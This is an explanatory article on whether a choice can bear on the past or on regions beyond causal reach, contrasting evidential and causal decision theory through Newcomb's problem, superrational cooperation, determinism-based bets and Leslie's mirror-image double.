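# Claims that a choice can affect the past or places beyond the observable universe, and why they are disputed

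## Two ways a choice can bear on the world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that will follow from her choice. According to some of its arguments for cooperation, an agent who cooperates makes it more likely that similar agents cooperate too, even if they chose long ago or live too far away for any signal to ever pass between them and her. Defenders of these arguments think a choice can bear on the world in a way that involves no causation, and they do not believe that anything travels backwards in time or faster than light. Critics doubt that any such way exists, or that it should matter to someone deciding what to do.

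The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives a case much like this one. A reformer whose only goal is to reduce suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can remove a bit more of it, which raises her utility (a number for how good an outcome is by an agent's own standards) by 1. Or she can help a stranger build a society that makes art and does science, which does nothing for her goal but is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. An art lover in the mirror-image position lives beyond the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. She already has nearly all the art she wants, and she could easily relieve a good deal of misery around her. The two can never communicate. Oesterheld argues that if they think alike, the reformer should still help the stranger,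 because her doing so makes it more likely that the art lover relieves the misery. Supporters now call the proposal evidential cooperation in large worlds.

A good deal depends on what "makes it more likely" means there. Decision theorists have two exact ways of spelling it out.

### Expected utility, computed in two ways

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities must depend somehow on the act. Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student who overlooks this. The student reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies. Suppose that passing is worth 100 to him, that the effort of studying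 lowers his utility by 10, and that studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 90%. Then his expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 if he studies and 0.4 × 100 = 40 if he doesn't.

The obvious way to read "the probability of passing if he studies" is as a conditional probability. For a state of the world S and an act A, this is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

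P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

The probability of S given A is, loosely, the share of possibilities where A holds in which S also holds. This reading works for the student because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it.

One event can be evidence for another without causing it, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Suppose the coin lands heads either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. The probability of heads on the second toss is then 68% if the first lands heads and 32% if it lands tails, a difference of 36 percentage points. The first toss doesn't affect the second; it is only evidence of the coin's bias. An act's *evidential influence* on an event is the same kind of difference, between the event's probability given that act and its probability given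 another, whether or not the act causes the event. An act has *causal influence* when it changes what happens through a physical chain of events.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts conditional probabilities straight into the average. The philosopher Brad Armendt sets out the rule as Richard Jeffrey published it in 1965. With u for utility, it comes to

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ).

The sum runs over all the possible states of the world, Sᵢ, exactly one of which is actual. V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that one had done A, which is why people describe EDT as the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news.

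Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Its formula therefore needs a probability that responds only to what the act brings about. In a letter of 1972 to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", which logicians abbreviate as A > S:

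U(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × u(A & Sᵢ).

Lewis's own version, from 1981, does without such conditionals. He divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses" Kᵢ, each of them a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × u(A & Kᵢ).

A does not appear in P(Kᵢ), so an agent who follows CDT holds fixed her beliefs about anything the act cannot affect. An agent who follows EDT lets her beliefs about the whole world change with the act she is considering. In most of life this makes no difference, because the acts that are evidence of good outcomes also help cause them.

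### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which it does make a difference comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would one-box. She knows all of this.

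| | The forecast was one box | The forecast was both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower row is better by $1,000. Decision theorists say in such a case that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

Let dollars stand for utility, and suppose the agent gives a probability of 1% to the opaque box being full. Nothing she does now can cause it to be full or empty, so under CDT the 1% stays put whichever act she considers:

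- One-boxing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The choice of 1% is immaterial. Any other fixed figure moves both totals up or down together, and two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead.

Under EDT the probability that the box is full varies with the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about choosers of either sort, then the box is full with probability 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing:

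- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Two-boxing is worth $11,000 on both theories, because the agent would have a 1% credence in a full box if she were nearly certain of taking both. The theories differ over the value of one-boxing, which she does not expect to do. Under CDT she should value it using her current credence, and under EDT using the credence she would have on learning that she had one-boxed.

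The predictor can be far less reliable than that. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) shows that EDT favours one-boxing when the prediction's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here r is one thousandth, so the threshold is 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. A weak correlation is therefore enough to produce the disagreement when one prize is much larger than the other, even without superhuman predictors or perfect copies.

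### The prisoner's dilemma and superrationality

Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither has to consider reputation or retaliation. Lewis gives the dilemma Newcomb's payoffs: each player may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* doesn't take the thousand. The other player replaces the predictor. Her choice is causally independent of mine, but it is a fair guide to mine if she is enough like me. Lewis adds that the predictive process may run before, during or after the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. The same structure therefore covers both past and distant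 events.

In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described trying the dilemma on twenty friends. Each sent him a C (cooperate) or a D (defect), which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their pairing and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter thought the right answer was C. He argued that if reasoning settles the matter at all, it settles it the same way for every good reasoner in the same position, just as any two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will both write 39. The only outcomes worth comparing, on this argument, are all C and all D. He called a group of reasoners *superrational* if each takes into account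 that the others are rational and are relying on one another to be so. Fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. Any one of the six would have earned $39 by switching alone. Hofstadter's claim concerned how ideal reasoners would choose, so the result does not refute it, but it does suggest that being clever and receiving the same letter is not enough to make people reason alike. Some of the six had cooperated for reasons unrelated to his argument, and one had tossed a coin.

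Hofstadter coined the name, but Oesterheld traces the basic argument to papers by Lawrence Davis in 1977 and Terence Horgan in 1981. Nozick had already described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in 1969. Paul Almond in 2010 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 briefly discussed this kind of cooperation with other civilisations, and Oesterheld's 2017 paper was the first to develop the idea at length.

### What we can see and what we can affect

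Unlike Hofstadter's friends, the reformer and the art lover could not telephone each other even if the rules allowed it. One lies outside the other's observable universe, but the limit on what an agent can affect is much tighter than that. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the radius of the observable universe at 46.4 billion light years. Our *causal reach*, the region we could ever affect by acting now, has a radius of only 16.5 billion. (Both figures are present-day distances.) Less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe lie within our causal reach, and about three more leave it every year.

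The reason is the expansion of space. Galaxies lie in space rather like marks on a rubber band that somebody is stretching, and on the standard cosmological model the stretching speeds up without end. Light always moves at the same speed, but each successive stretch between one cluster of galaxies and the next takes it longer to cross. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2 (2026)* gives the formula for the farthest distance from which light setting out at time t can ever arrive:

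R = a(t) × ∫ dt′/a(t′), with the integral running from t to infinity.

Here a(t) is the scale of space at time t, and the speed of light is 1. In each short interval dt′, light covers a distance dt′/a(t′), measured on a grid that expands with space. If a grows exponentially, these distances shrink so fast that their sum is finite even over infinite time. By symmetry, the same sum limits how far a signal sent from here at time t can travel. According to Ord, a ray that set out at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light years. A ray arriving here today has covered 46.4 billion, which leaves the 16.5 billion. Regions more than 62.9 billion light years apart can never affect each other, however early the signal starts.

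All this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, which recent data have put in some doubt. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, is decaying. One model they examine points towards an eventual collapse of the universe. The barrier may therefore not be permanent, but the arguments for cooperation do not need a permanent barrier. It is enough that no signal from the reformer's choice reaches the art lover before she makes her own.

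### Cause, evidence and reason

Discussions of the reformer's case tend to run together three claims, and a person can accept one of them without the others.

One is that her choice causes the art lover to relieve the misery. If the standard cosmology is right, the distances rule this out. The corresponding claim about a past event would be retrocausation, or causation backwards in time. The main defenders of cooperation reject the causal claim. Oesterheld says that our actions cannot causally influence agents elsewhere in the multiverse, and Hofstadter denies relying on telepathy or "bizarre forms of causality". The philosopher John Leslie holds in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991) that one can ensure what a perfect replica does, but even he grants that one does not cause it.

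A weaker claim is that the reformer's choice is evidence about the art lover's, meaning that the art lover is more likely to help given that the reformer helps than given that she does not. These probabilities are somebody's degrees of belief. Oesterheld points out that speaking of a correlation between two single decisions makes sense only on this reading of probability. So the claim can hold for an agent who knows little about the other's choice and fail for one who has already found out what it was. The difference between the two probabilities, called the evidential influence, can be large or small. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an evidential influence of 98 percentage points on the million being there, while for an unknown being in another part of the universe the figure might be a tiny fraction of one point.

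A further claim is that such evidence gives the reformer a reason to act. Suppose the art lover's help would be worth 100 to her, and that to help the stranger she must give up the 1 she could have gained for her own cause. Under EDT, she should help if the evidential influence is above 1%, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. Under CDT, the size of this influence is irrelevant, because helping leaves the reformer worse off by 1 whether or not the art lover helps. Lewis took the CDT view without disputing the evidence. He wrote that he would defect however certain the two partners might be that they would decide alike.

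Many defenders prefer the phrase "acausal influence" for evidential influence that they think should guide a choice even though there is no causal influence. The phrase combines a claim about evidence with a claim about reasons for choosing, and it uses a word that most people associate with causes. Hofstadter had the same difficulty with his slogan, "I'll choose C and then everyone will", which he thought correct but misleadingly phrased. He preferred to say that if reasoning guides him to C, it will guide everyone else there too.

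## Can a choice settle what has already happened?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem decides whether to put the million in the opaque box, and acts on that decision, before the agent chooses. So if her choice bears on whether the million is there, it bears on something in the past. Nozick deliberately excluded backward causation when he published the problem. He wrote that if the predictor could see into the future and watch her open the box, there would be no puzzle, and she should take only the opaque box. He asked readers to assume that her decision has no effect on the prediction and plays no part in explaining it. In his version, the predictor examines her beforehand and uses a theory to predict what she will do.

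Someone who one-boxes and announces that this "makes it the case" that the million is there could mean three things. She could mean that she *changes* the past, so that the box was empty yesterday and then, thanks to her, was full yesterday, which is a contradiction. Nobody can change the future in this sense either. A driver who brakes in time does not remove a crash from the future, because there was never going to be a crash. She could mean that she *causes* the past, which would be retrocausation, with the box full all along partly because of what she did later. Or she could mean that she *settles* the past. In that case her choice fixes what must always have been true, without altering it and perhaps without causing it. This last idea applies to a deterministic world, in which a given past allows only one choice.

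### Dummett's dancing chief

In *Bringing About the Past*, the philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) asked whether it is absurd to do something now so that something else should already have happened. In his first example, a father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago and that a few people survived, and he prays that his son was among them. Dummett had heard that Orthodox Jewish theologians consider such a prayer blasphemous because it asks God for a logical impossibility. He disagreed, because the father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning, and a God who knows the future could have taken the prayer into account when the ship sank.

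A sceptic may still call the prayer pointless, because it will fail if the son has drowned and is unnecessary if he hasn't. Dummett noticed that people in London had used the same argument against taking shelter during the bombing. Either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't, so shelter is either useless or unnecessary. The flaw, roughly, is that you may survive because you take shelter. The argument about prayer differs only in its tenses, so anyone who rejects the argument about shelter needs a further reason to accept the one about prayer.

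To look for such a reason, Dummett set theology aside and imagined a tribe whose young men leave every second year to hunt lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. Observers go with them and report to the chief on whether they were brave. To make them brave, the chief dances for all six days, including the last two, when the hunt is over. We tell him that dancing on those two days is useless. He replies that an earlier chief used to stop after four days, with disastrous results, and that the young men also behaved badly on the two occasions when illness made him stop after four days.

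Suppose the chief tries to dance after observers have returned and reported that the men were cowards. If he succeeds, dancing does not guarantee bravery. If his limbs will not move, the men's bravery seems to be what enables him to dance. Dummett describes a run of results that avoids both conclusions. Occasionally the chief dances although the men were cowards, but too rarely to spoil the correlation. Occasionally something unrelated, such as a snakebite, stops him. Fairly often he dances, and it later emerges that the observers lied and the men were brave. A chief with this experience could reasonably go on believing that his dancing is correlated with earlier bravery and that he can dance whenever he likes. But he would have to give up the belief that he can find out how the men behaved independently of whether he intends to dance. Most of us would sooner give up one of the other two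 beliefs, but Dummett knew of no argument that would compel the chief to do so.

This removes a logical objection to acting for the sake of the past, but it is not evidence that anyone has ever been in the chief's position. Even in the story, a causalist (a supporter of CDT) could suggest that the correlated events have a common cause, an earlier factor that produces both. A healthy season might make the hunters bold and also keep the chief well, which would fit the failures in the years when he fell ill.

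Philosophers still disagree about how much the chief may know. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past is no more problematic than bringing about the future, but sees no need to restrict the agent's knowledge. Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, thinks several critics have misread Dummett as requiring an ignorant agent. *The impossibility of backwards causation* argues that Dummett's conditions instead support the view that agents cannot cause past events.

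The chief's ignorance is much less of a problem for evidential influence. Dummett does not let the chief answer that dancing works only when he doesn't know the outcome, because that would make his idea of a cause too unlike ours. But evidential influence normally disappears once an agent learns the outcome in some other way. A one-boxer can hold that her choice is evidence about what is in the box, that she is free to choose either way, and that a friend could look inside. She only has to admit that once the friend has told her what is there, leaving the thousand behind will no longer give her better news about the box.

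### The argument from determinism

In Dummett's story the link between the dance and the hunt is an unexplained regularity. Determinism would provide a link between every choice and the past, and it leads to an argument that choices settle what the past was:

1. A complete description of the world long ago, together with the laws of nature, entails what the agent will do today.
2. She is nevertheless free to do either of two things.
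3. If she had done the other one, either the description or the laws would have been false.
4. So she is free to do something that would have required a different past or different laws.

Philosophers know this reasoning best as an argument against free will. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and the Possibility of Time Travel*, Vihvelin (2023) describes the Consequence argument as the claim that, if determinism is true, our lack of causal power over the past and the laws of nature implies that we are equally powerless over the future. Compatibilists, who believe that an agent can be free in a deterministic world, need to keep step 2. Some defenders of acausal influence also keep it, and then accept step 4 as a surprising truth about what we can do.

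Suppose an engineer copies a computer program's complete state on Monday and locks the copy in a vault. The program runs in a sealed simulation with nothing random in it, and on Friday it deliberates and presses the left-hand button. The engineer then runs the Monday copy with the same inputs, and it also presses the left-hand button. So it was true all week that the state in the vault leads to "left". Had the program pressed the right-hand button on Friday, it would have been true all week that the state leads to "right". Nothing in the vault changed, yet which of these was true seems to have been up to the program, if anything is ever up to a deterministic agent. Compatibilists readily accept that the program decided part of its future, even though that future was as fixed as its past.

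David Lewis was a compatibilist, and he accepted step 4 in only one sense. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) he distinguished a weak ability to break a law from a strong one. Suppose that the past and the laws entail that a woman keeps her hand down. She has the *weak* ability if she can raise it and some event would have violated a law if she had. She has the *strong* ability only if raising it would itself violate a law or cause a violation. Lewis thought that we have only the weak ability. On his theory of counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened), the nearest possible world in which she raises her hand matches ours until shortly before she moves. Then a small miracle, perhaps the firing of a neuron that in fact did not fire, violates our laws. After that, her hand goes up lawfully. The miracle comes before the act, so the act does not cause it.

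The same distinction applies to the past. An agent could be able to do something such that the past would have been different, without being able to *make* it different. Settling the past requires only the first, weaker ability. On Lewis's theory, we lack even that ability over the distant past, because if we had acted differently, the actual laws would not have held and the distant past would have been the same. The philosopher Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that if the agent had raised her hand, the laws would still have held, and the past would have differed all the way back in the exact arrangement of its atoms.

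Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) that we control neither the past nor the laws, but we cannot hold both fixed and still vary the choice. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) argues that standard theories of counterfactuals run into trouble whether they vary the past or the laws, and that this causes problems for CDT too. EDT does not require choosing between them. An agent who follows it asks what the past was like given that she raises her hand. If she is certain of the laws, she concludes that the past was one that leads to her raising it.

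### Betting on the Past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed invented a bet that gives someone a reason to care about the exact arrangement of atoms long ago. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must accept one of two bets on a proposition P. P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that she now lowers her hand, which is how she accepts Bet 2. Suzie is certain of determinism and believes that she is free to take either bet.

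| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | She wins $10 | She loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | She wins $1 | She loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in each column, so it dominates. Nothing that Suzie does can affect 10 million BC, so under CDT her probability for P, which we can call p, is the same for both bets:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1.
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead of Bet 2 whatever p is. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, then the past did not make her take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows before she chooses that she can neither win $10 nor lose $10. Under EDT, Bet 1 is therefore worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

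Ahmed thinks this is a stronger objection to CDT than Newcomb's problem. It requires only a belief in determinism, which plenty of sensible people hold, and no fantastic predictor. And while many philosophers defend two-boxing, everyone he asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them denied that CDT favours Bet 1. The poll was informal, and he gives no numbers. In his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he concludes that we should think of a decision as a choice between roads that were always separate, rather than as a fork in one road.

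The problem does not depend on strict determinism either. Ahmed supposes that the laws make the match between the past and Suzie's act only 80% reliable. The first bet now wins $3 or loses $1, and the second wins $1 or loses $3. The first bet still dominates, yet it loses 20 cents on average (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1), while the second gains 20 cents (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3). But a two-boxer has less reason to concede here, because this version is so close to a Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor.

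### What causalists reply

One reply is that Suzie has no decision to make. The decision theorist James Joyce argued in 2016 that whatever the agent in such a case does, she could not have done otherwise, and so could not have done better. If every state of the world that she considers allows only one act, she is finding out what she will do rather than deciding it. Joyce can still treat most choices in a deterministic world as real. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella need only consider rain and no rain, and neither determines what she does.

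Sandgren and Williamson, who are causalists themselves, find Joyce's view unsatisfying in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). Suzie does not know which bet the past determines her to take, so both look as open to her as any two options do. They also describe a bet that loses 100 in one state of the world and wins 200 in another. Both states determine that the agent takes the bet. A third state determines that she refuses it, and refusing is then worth 100. Barbara is almost certain that she is in the losing state, and Ian is almost certain that he is in the winning one. It seems plain that Barbara should refuse and Ian should accept, but on Joyce's view there is no advice to give either of them.

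Sandgren and Williamson propose adding a step to CDT. Before calculating expected utilities, the agent excludes every outcome that she knows would break the laws of nature and rescales her probabilities over the rest. This leaves only a $1 loss for Bet 1 and a $1 gain for Bet 2, so Suzie takes Bet 2. In the usual Newcomb problem she excludes nothing, because a predictor who is right 99% of the time can make a mistake without breaking any law, so she still takes both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson insist that this is not a form of EDT, since the agent ignores the $10 prize because aiming at it is futile, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news.

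Sandgren and Williamson's theory runs into trouble if Suzie is only 99% sure that the past and her bet must match. They leave her choice open in this case, and under the strictest rule they consider, she goes back to Bet 1. If the match then fails one time in a hundred, her 1% doubt has led her to swap a bet that gains 89 cents on average for one that loses 89 cents. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon raises a separate worry about whether their theory supports two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

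Schwarz is more willing to take Bet 1. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021) he compares P to a prediction that the agent will lower her hand, which would be good news if true but is outside her control. He suspects that the appeal of Bet 2 comes largely from the wording. If P means only that the past causes her to take Bet 2, then P is partly about what she does now, and she can make it false in the ordinary way by taking Bet 1. The same is true if the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her hand. To test CDT, P should be a list of possible arrangements of matter in the distant past, with no mention of her. With P defined that way, Schwarz leans towards the dominant option, though he does not claim a strong intuition. His point about wording also applies to the program in the vault, because "this state leads to left" is partly about Friday even though it sounds like a fact about Monday.

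Schwarz does see a serious problem for CDT in a companion case, which Williamson and Sandgren discuss at length in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). A scientist who is almost certain that a deterministic theory is true must endorse or deny it in a paper, and she wants only to be right. Suppose the theory is true and she endorses it. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, the theory would have been false, and her denial would have been correct. So she could do no worse by denying a theory she firmly believes. Williamson and Sandgren avoid this result by bringing in impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same but the agent does something else. Dorr's account also gives the right answer here, but it fails if she has to endorse or deny a claim about the exact state of the universe long ago. Adam Elga argues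 in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory in a broad class that includes CDT can support both betting sensibly on the laws and two-boxing when the payoffs depend on those same laws.

Determinism is thus a real difficulty for CDT, but it helps the case for cooperation less than one might hope. Someone who adopts Sandgren and Williamson's theory can take Bet 2 and still defect against a partner who merely resembles her, because the two could choose differently without breaking a law of nature.

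### Practice runs with play money

The computer scientist Gary Drescher suggested in 2006 that we imagine rehearsing Newcomb's problem. Before choosing with real money, the agent plays as many rounds as she likes with play money. The opaque box is full whenever she takes it alone and empty whenever she takes both. She tries reaching for one box and grabbing the second at the last moment, letting the number of letters in a made-up sentence decide for her, and spinning round until she is dizzy, but the predictor is right every time. After enough rounds, she will probably feel that she can fill or empty the box at will.

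The agent might have worried that prudent people tend to take one box and also tend to find it full, and that her own choice would not be a sign of anything once she made it deliberately. The rehearsals count against that worry, because she has chosen in many different ways and the link has held. But a two-boxer accepts all these results and can repeat the dominance argument for each round. She has learned what goes with each choice, but they disagree about what she would have had if she had chosen differently in the same round.

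The rehearsals also require an extraordinarily good predictor. A predictor who judged people by their general character would do badly at guessing what a dizzy person will grab, but might still do well when a million real dollars are at stake. So most of the correlations that matter in practice would fail Drescher's test, even if they hold for serious choices.

Everyday correlations with the past often fail for a different reason. In *The practical arrow* (2023), Price imagines that choosing a certain kind of doughnut is a sign of a Berlin childhood. An onlooker who sees a woman choose one can reasonably conclude that she probably grew up there. But even if the woman has forgotten where she grew up, she cannot sensibly choose it *in order to* have grown up in Berlin, because choosing for that reason undermines the usual correlation. Price takes this to be what Frank Ramsey meant in 1929 when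 he wrote that our present volitions are, for us, irrelevant to any past event, although other people can treat them as signs of it. According to Price, physics supplies evidential links in both directions of time, but our deliberation breaks the links to the past because it comes between the past event and the act.

Newcomb's predictor avoids this problem because its forecast takes the agent's deliberation into account. Few past events involve such a forecast. For example, a choice made today can be evidence about how kindly guards treated their prisoners in an old war only if something that shaped the guards' deliberation also shapes the chooser's.

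### Entropy, records and control

Price's explanation starts from agents, but others start from physics. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so it is puzzling that the past should be out of reach at all. The philosopher David Albert looks for the answer in entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same on a large scale. The universe began in a state of extremely low entropy, and Albert argues that this is why the present contains records of the past, such as footprints and memories, but none of the future.

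In *Backward Causation*, Stradis (2022) says that event x causes event y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. To find out what would have happened without x, we start from the present state of the world and change it just enough to remove x. We then discard any microscopic arrangement that could not have come from a low-entropy beginning, and run the laws of physics forwards or backwards from the rest. If y is in the past, the altered present normally still contains records of it, so y happens in nearly all the remaining histories, and x did not cause it. There are no such records of the future, so removing x can easily remove a later event.

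Albert accepts an odd consequence. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no trace, and that someone has just kept her fingers still. If we alter the present so that she snaps them instead, the altered present also contains no record of Atlantis, and hardly any of the histories that lead to it include the city. By Albert's test, then, her not snapping her fingers caused Atlantis to exist. He replies that nobody could notice this, because without a record we would have no reason to think Atlantis existed.

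Stradis finds the consequence harder to accept, because small events seem to vanish without trace all the time. If a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty, and no record of the splash remains, then whatever anyone does today probably caused it. He answers that the records still exist but are scattered. The splash makes a ripple, the ripple startles a dragonfly, and a frog eats the dragonfly. Each such trace is very weak evidence by itself, but the traces multiply as they weaken, and Stradis argues that together they still make the splash highly probable. The traces would also exist if people acted differently today, so what people do today did not cause the splash.

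He uses the same idea against two cases in which people seem to control the past. In one, from Mathias Frisch, a pianist is playing a piece that repeats a melody, with a different ending each time. She cannot remember whether she has played the melody once or twice, but she knows that she always plays the piece correctly. If she plays the second ending, she has almost certainly played the melody twice. If her ending is the only record of this, then by Albert's test it causes her to have played the melody twice, and she knows that it does. Albert answered that she does not control the past, because she cannot benefit from it. Alison Fernandes then described a case in which someone does benefit. A scientist rewards a man who is expert at swatting flies if a screen shows that a fly passed the man's face a moment ago. Apart from the screen, the only record of whether a fly passed is whether he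 swats or keeps still.

Stradis denies that either person causes anything in the past, and so denies that they control it. The pianist's brain must hold some trace of what she has played, or her ending could not be a reliable sign of it. There are also traces in the light that has left through the window and in the movement of the air. If she had played the other ending, all these traces would still exist and would still indicate the same number of melodies. If we stipulate that no such traces exist, Albert's test does imply backward causation, but nobody could tell that the stipulation was true.

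The argument assumes that events generally leave several records, which Stradis calls plausible but does not prove. He allows that this may not hold for an event as slight as a dust particle falling on Mars long ago. Suzie's bet depends on details at least as fine as that, so the argument may not apply to it.

Scattered records also do not remove evidential influence. When the pianist plays the second ending, that is excellent evidence that she has played the melody twice, however many traces remain in the air, as long as she has not examined them. If she had, they would screen off her choice, meaning that her ending would add no evidence. But suppose she has not examined them, and someone offers her $100 for having played the melody twice. If she plays the second ending to collect the money, she is no longer simply following the score, so her ending is no longer evidence of what she played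 before.

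## Can a choice settle what a distant copy does?

If the pianist plays her ending for money, it is no longer good evidence of what she played before, but it can still be evidence about an exact copy of her. A copy offered the same money at the same moment would reason as she does and change its playing in the same way. Copies are therefore the most favourable case for the idea that a choice can settle events it does not cause.

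### Leslie's double

Leslie imagines crossing a plain and reaching what looks like an enormous mirror. He pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetric, and the hand belongs to his double, a perfect replica with left and right reversed. He concludes that the universe must also be deterministic, since otherwise the double could not have moved exactly as Leslie did. He thinks a person can still be free in a deterministic world. He then throws a stone and kills a bird, and at the same instant his double throws a stone and kills another.

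Leslie denies that he has thrown two stones, because his double's hand accelerated the second one. The two halves of the universe do interact, since he can see his double and bump into him, but each man acts from causes on his own side. Suppose Leslie sees a snake creeping up on his double. He infers that another snake is creeping up on him and runs because he is afraid of that one, while his double runs out of his own fear.

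Even so, Leslie holds that by deciding to throw he *ensures* that his double throws. He means both that his decision makes him sure of it and that a fact would justify his being sure, namely that if he were to throw a stone, his double would too. He calls this relation quasi-causation and argues that it is as good as causation for getting things done. In his view, someone who wants a bird dead in the far half of the universe only has to kill one in the near half.

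Causation normally runs one way, but quasi-causation is reciprocal, so Leslie and his double each quasi-cause the other to throw. Each ensures the deaths of the same two birds, so only two die. Leslie sees no conflict in the double's throw being quasi-caused by him and also having ordinary causes in the double's own half. He also thinks that sharing responsibility does not dilute it. If each man commits a murder, each causes one death and ensures two, and Leslie has found no very strong reason to treat quasi-causal responsibility as morally quite different from causal responsibility.

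Leslie holds that a person can ensure behaviour that springs from shared factors, but not the factors themselves. For example, if a gene causes a disease and also tends to make people smoke, a man who lights a cigarette may quasi-cause his identical twin to light one. He does not quasi-cause his twin to have the gene or fall ill.

The limit is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the way Leslie explains ensuring. If neither man in fact throws, what would have happened if Leslie had thrown depends, as with Suzie's bets, on whether we vary the past or the laws. We could let the earlier state of both halves vary, so that both men throw. But then the factors behind their throwing would have been different too, and Leslie says nobody can ensure those. Or we could keep the past as it was and allow one of Lewis's small miracles in Leslie's brain, which is enough to make him throw but leaves his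 double standing still. Leslie says the double could not fail to throw, "granted that he really was my double". This holds the symmetry of the universe fixed, whereas a causalist would hold fixed what the double is actually doing.

### How alike the two must be

Leslie also imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica of himself. In the general form of the dilemma, each player gets M if both cooperate, and a player gets t more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

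| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | M | 0 |
| She defects | M + t | t |

If the players are so alike that they almost certainly choose the same, this is a twin prisoner's dilemma. But EDT can recommend cooperating with a much less similar partner. Let p be the chance that the two choose alike, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same whichever act she considers. Then under EDT:

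- Cooperating is worth pM, because she gets M only if the other player matches her.
- Defecting is worth t + (1 − p)M, because she gets t for certain, and M as well if the other player fails to match her.

Cooperating is better when pM > t + (1 − p)M. Collecting the terms in p gives 2pM > M + t, so the condition is

p > 1/2 + t/(2M).

This is the threshold that Lewis gave for Newcomb's problem, written in terms of the payoffs. (If the chance of a match differs between the two acts, p is the average.) With M at a million and t at 1,000, the threshold is 0.5005. Leslie lowers t to 1, and the threshold falls to 0.5000005. Equivalently, the evidential influence of one player's choice on the other's, which is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, must exceed t/M. In Leslie's case anything above one part in a million is enough. When the temptation is larger, the players must match more often. If t is half of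 M, they must match more than 75% of the time.

Leslie adds that it makes no difference why a match is imperfect. A good replica that goes wrong 8% of the time because of an irregular electricity supply is just as useful a guide as a crude replica that goes wrong equally often.

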